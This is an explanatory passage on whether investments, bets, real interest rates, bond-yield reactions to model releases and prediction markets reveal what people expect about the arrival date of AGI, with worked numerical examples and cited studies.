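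The American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital declared "AGI is here, now" in *2026*, an essay that Climateer Invest's *Sequoia Capital* (2026) dates to 14 January. The firm defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and admitted that the definition was imprecise. It's hard to think of a result that would prove the declaration wrong, because any useful agent can figure out some things and fails at others. The essay also lists agents that a business can already "hire", and Sequoia had invested in several of the companies selling them, including the legal AI firm Harvey.

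The same essay also makes forecasts that can be checked, unlike its claim about AGI. Sequoia estimated that agents could reliably complete tasks of about 30 minutes, and assumed that this length would double every seven months. On that trend, it expected agents to handle tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. These forecasts already look too slow. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, AI had reached three hours by April 2026, according to the figures Todd used, while Sequoia's trend gives about 40 minutes for that month. Even if the length kept doubling only every seven months, it would reach eight hours, a full working day, by about February 2027.

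Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, predicted in 2025 that by 2030 AI would be able to do about 80% of the work in most economically valuable jobs. He often describes this as 80% of 80% of jobs. If all jobs count equally, that is 64% of work, enough to meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter if AI also does the work better than people. Khosla predicted what AI would be able to do, so low use of AI at work doesn't count against him. A scorer would need to test AI on a random sample of jobs, including physical ones.

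Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". That phrase might mean a 20% chance on a generous reading and 60% on a strict one, so we won't learn much about his accuracy from whether AGI arrives by the end of 2027. His infrastructure forecasts are more specific. He expected the largest cluster of AI chips to draw about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. The 2026 figure looks reasonable, since by Amodei's estimate the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts that year. The 2030 cluster would use a fifth of the electricity that the United States now uses.

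Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund named after the essay. By the summer of 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% in six months after fees, the Wall Street Journal reported. It had invested heavily in companies that supply chips, electricity and data centres. Those companies profit when AI firms build more computing capacity, whether or not AGI follows, so the gain is much stronger evidence for his view of demand than for his AGI date.

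### Why a bet does not reveal a date

Suppose an investment returns 20 times the stake if AGI arrives within five years, and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of AGI arriving in time is 10%, the investment returns twice the stake on average (0.1 × 20). An investor who can spread money over many such bets should buy it, even while believing that AGI probably won't arrive in time.

The lowest probability that justifies the purchase is 1/20, or 5%. If the investor could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the minimum rises to about 8%. An observer can infer only that the buyer thinks the chance is higher than that. Khosla has long said that he will accept a 90% chance of failure for a 10% chance of changing the world, so reading his investments as forecasts would be a serious mistake.

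The size of the bet tells us a little more about the investor's confidence. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets, an investor should stake (20p − 1)/19 of their wealth on this bet, where p is the probability of success. That is about 5% if p is 10%, and 47% if p is 50%. Son looks very confident by this measure, since DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* (2026) describes his bet on AI as "all-in". But Son lost most of his fortune when technology shares crashed in 2000 and went on making enormous bets, so the size may mostly reflect his taste for risk.

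Real investments in AI can also pay off without AGI. Suppose an investor sees a 5% chance of AGI, which would return 20 times the stake, and a 40% chance of AI that is very useful but falls short of AGI, which would return three times the stake. The average return is 0.05 × 20 + 0.4 × 3, or 2.2 times the stake. The second case contributes 1.2 times the stake, which would justify the investment even if AGI were impossible.

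Fees weaken the link further when the money belongs to other people. Many funds charge about 2% of assets a year and 20% of any profit. If a manager puts $100 million of clients' money into the 20-fold bet when the chance of success is only 3%, the clients lose 40% on average, even before fees. The manager would take 20% of the $1.9 billion profit if the bet succeeded, worth $11.4 million on average, and would collect the yearly fee either way. Managers have less reason to make such a bet if they invest their own savings alongside their clients', and a bad loss may also end their careers. Even so, the manager breaks even at a lower probability of success than the clients do.

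An investor who can sell early doesn't need an opinion about AGI. For example, if a company's value has a 60% chance of doubling at its next funding round and a 40% chance of halving, its shares return 1.4 times the stake on average. That return depends on how excited the next buyers will be. Sales are just as hard to interpret. In October 2025 SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion, but it was raising money partly for its investment in OpenAI, so the sale isn't good evidence that it had lost faith in AI.

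Investors may also buy AI shares out of fear, without necessarily expecting AGI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents generated apart from Chen's preface, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against an AI boom that leaves them worse off. If such an investor would value each dollar twice as much after losing their job to AI, the 20-fold bet becomes worth making at a probability of 2.5% instead of 5%.

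### Bets that would reveal one

A bet is informative about a date if it pays only when AGI arrives by then and costs the bettor money when it doesn't. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Gary Marcus agreed on something close to this at the end of 2024. If AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $20,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $2,000. The bet favors Brundage if the chance that AI succeeds is above 2,000/22,000, or about 9%, and Marcus if it is lower. The sums are small and go to charity, so both may have had other reasons for betting. But bets like this at several odds and deadlines would show a person's arrival distribution.

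People who expect AGI to transform the economy have good reason to want the winnings from a bet in advance. A sceptic could pay an executive $1 million now in exchange for a promise of $2 million at the end of 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived. At 5% interest a year, the $1 million would grow to about $1.22 million by then, so the executive gains on average only if the chance of AGI is above 1 − 1.22/2, or 39%. An executive who claims the chance is 80% but refuses these terms needs a good explanation, which might be a dispute over what counts as AGI.

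Investors could make similar commitments. A fund manager who predicts AGI by 2030 could agree to return five years of fees if it hasn't arrived by then. A wrong date would then cost the manager money, whereas under the usual terms a fund can do well for years while its manager keeps pushing the date back.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Market prices combine the bets of many people, and some economists think that interest rates should indicate whether investors expect transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, assume that people like to spread their spending over time. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. People also have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone, because their savings would then be useless. Either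 expectation should therefore raise the real interest rate, the rate after inflation.

The simplest version of the argument is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The term ρ measures impatience and rises with the risk of extinction, while σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues define as a transformative boom, gives 31%.

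Investors are uncertain whether such a boom will happen, and the amount that a small chance of one should add to a bond's yield depends on its probability. Suppose that growth either stays at 1% or jumps to 30% at the end of 2030, and that investors are pricing a ten-year bond at the end of 2026. If growth stays at 1%, the interest rate is 2% throughout, so $1 due in ten years is worth e^(−0.20), or 82 cents, today. If growth jumps, the rate is 2% for four years and 31% for six, so the same $1 is worth e^(−1.94), or 14 cents. Weighting the two prices by their probabilities and converting the result to a yearly yield gives these figures.

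| Chance of a boom from the end of 2030 | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 25% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 19.4% |

A 10% chance of extinction by the end of the ten years would give a yield of 3.1%, nearly the same as a 10% chance of a boom. So even if the theory is right, a high yield doesn't reveal whether investors expect extinction or a boom.

Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, when real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly wrong. Rates are now higher. Investors accepted a real yield of 1.843% at a November 2025 auction of ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025). The ten-year real yield was 2.92% on 16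 November 2026, up from 2.63% ten days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's estimate, in FRED's *10-Year Real Interest Rate* (2026), is lower but has also risen, from 1.92% in June to 2.47% in October.

By the table, a yield of 2.92% implies a chance of about 11%, but that figure depends heavily on what the yield would be without AI. If the normal rate is 1%, close to the long-run average of 0.98% in Multpl's *10 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026), the implied chance is 21%. If it is 2.5%, the chance is only 5%. Government borrowing, central bank policy and inflation risk all affect the normal rate, and the yield has been high before without AGI in prospect. Multpl gives a high of 2.89% in November 2008, and investors earned more than 4% on these bonds in early 2000.

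The figures seem hard to reconcile with investors believing that a boom starting in 2030 is as likely as not. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that technology takes decades to spread, investors could expect AGI in 2028 and still see no reason to expect 30% growth in the 2030s.

Yields on longer bonds give some evidence of what investors expect in later years. In March 2026, when the ten-year real yield was about 1.9%, the 30-year real yield was about 2.7%, judging by Convextrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). Together, these yields imply a real yield of about 3.1% a year for the last 20 of the 30 years, or (30 × 2.7 − 10 × 1.9)/20. Investors who were sure of a long boom after 2036 would have demanded about ten times that yield.

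### Objections to the interest-rate argument

The link between growth and interest rates is weaker in practice than in the worked example. Chow and colleagues compared growth forecasts with real rates across many countries. On average, the real rate rose by about half a percentage point for each one-point rise in expected growth. At that ratio, a jump to 30% growth would raise the rate to about 17% instead of 31%. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

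Uncertainty can instead lower interest rates, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more to be safe. In Chow and colleagues' equation for uncertain growth, the rate falls by Var/(2σ²), where Var is the variance of growth. With σ at 1 and a standard deviation of ten percentage points, this lowers the rate by half a point, enough to offset the effect of a modest rise in expected growth. Offsetting the whole effect of a jump to 30% growth would take a standard deviation of about 76 points. Chow and colleagues also accept that rates might not rise if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, or if a stream of new products keeps extra money as desirable as ever.

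A more serious objection is that AGI could lower interest rates, depending on who receives the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who models an economy where AI automates most labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. If AGI would have these effects, low rates are not evidence that investors doubt it is coming.

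Share prices are an even less reliable guide. Chow and colleagues give four reasons: shares would be worthless after a catastrophe, a government might seize an AI company's profits, higher interest rates would reduce the present value of future profits, and the company that builds AGI might be private. The last reason is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public.

### How bonds react to new models

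If beliefs about AI affect interest rates, yields should move when an important model comes out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, whereas the simple theory predicts that good news about AI will raise them. The fall began before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model, and lasted for about six weeks afterwards.

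Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether the median AGI date on Metaculus moved earlier or later in the surrounding weeks. Yields fell mainly around the 17 of the 30 releases where the date moved earlier. To test whether this was luck, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, random dates gave results as extreme as those for the 17 releases less than 1% of the time, after they corrected for the number of bonds tested. For all 30 releases the figure was about 4%, rising to 13% when they doubled the window. The pattern is fairly strong but depends on the window. Andrews and Farboodi had already found falling yields in a 2025 version of the paper that covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, so the fall isn't just due to the many releases in 2025.

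The meaning of the fall is much less clear. In a simple model where everyone shares the gains, it would mean that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for investors to draw either conclusion from faster progress in AI. Andrews and Farboodi suggest instead that AI may enrich shareholders at the expense of people who buy bonds, that wealthy winners may save more, or that faster growth might make US government debt look safer. Their data can't settle which explanation is right.

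Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, points out that the total fall in yields implied by the original estimates is too large, since the releases of 2023 and 2024 alone would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points. Björkegren added models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the open releases and fell by about as much around the closed ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with the later result of Andrews and Farboodi.

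Open and closed models use much the same technology, so investors may be reacting more to who will profit from AI than to how soon AGI will come. Both studies suggest that bond investors take AI into account. But nobody can convert a change in yields into a change in an AGI date while economists disagree about whether good news should raise or lower yields.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus asks about AGI directly. Its question requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, score well on several knowledge tests and show general robotic ability, including assembling a model car from instructions. In February 2026 the median forecast was 2033. An AI that could do every office job would still not meet the criteria if it couldn't assemble the car. Changes in the forecast date can also mislead about the general direction of progress. Andrews and Farboodi found that even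 the model releases that pushed the date later tended to make forecasts more optimistic on other Metaculus questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040.

Unlike forecasters on Metaculus, traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi stake money. They buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents can be read as a 20% chance. Both markets have listed AGI contracts that depend on OpenAI announcing AGI, so the prices of those contracts are forecasts of what the company will say.

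Even if the rule for settling a contract is perfect, a long wait distorts the price. Suppose a "yes" contract pays $1 at the end of 2030 if AGI has arrived, a "no" contract pays $1 if it hasn't, and the two together cost $1. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere values a guaranteed dollar in four years at 82 cents, and so values each contract at 82% of its expected payout.

| Trader's probability of AGI | Buys "yes" below | Buys "no" if "yes" costs more than |
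|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 cents | 26 cents |
| 50% | 41 cents | 59 cents |
| 90% | 74 cents | 92 cents |

If "yes" costs 20 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 10% has no reason to bet against it, because "no" would cost 80 cents and, with the payout years away, is worth only 74 cents to them. Enthusiasts can therefore keep the price of an unlikely event well above its probability for years. With one year left, the range of "yes" prices at which this trader wouldn't bet either way shrinks to about 10 to 14 cents. Paying interest on the money traders have staked, as Kalshi has done, also narrows the range.

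Disputes over the result pull prices towards the middle. Suppose the market would pay "yes" 70% of the time if AGI had arrived, and 10% of the time if it hadn't but a company had announced it. The fair price is then 16 cents if the chance of AGI is 10% (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 10), and 46 cents if the chance is 60%. Brockman's ambiguous briefing in September 2026 could easily have started such a dispute, with traders betting on how a judge would read his words.

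AGI might also change what the winnings are worth. If a trader gives AGI a 50% chance and expects a dollar to be worth half as much with AGI as without it, the fair price of "yes" is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 33 cents. The price then understates the trader's belief by 17 percentage points. Someone who expects AGI to make money worthless, or to kill everyone, has no reason to buy "yes" at any price.
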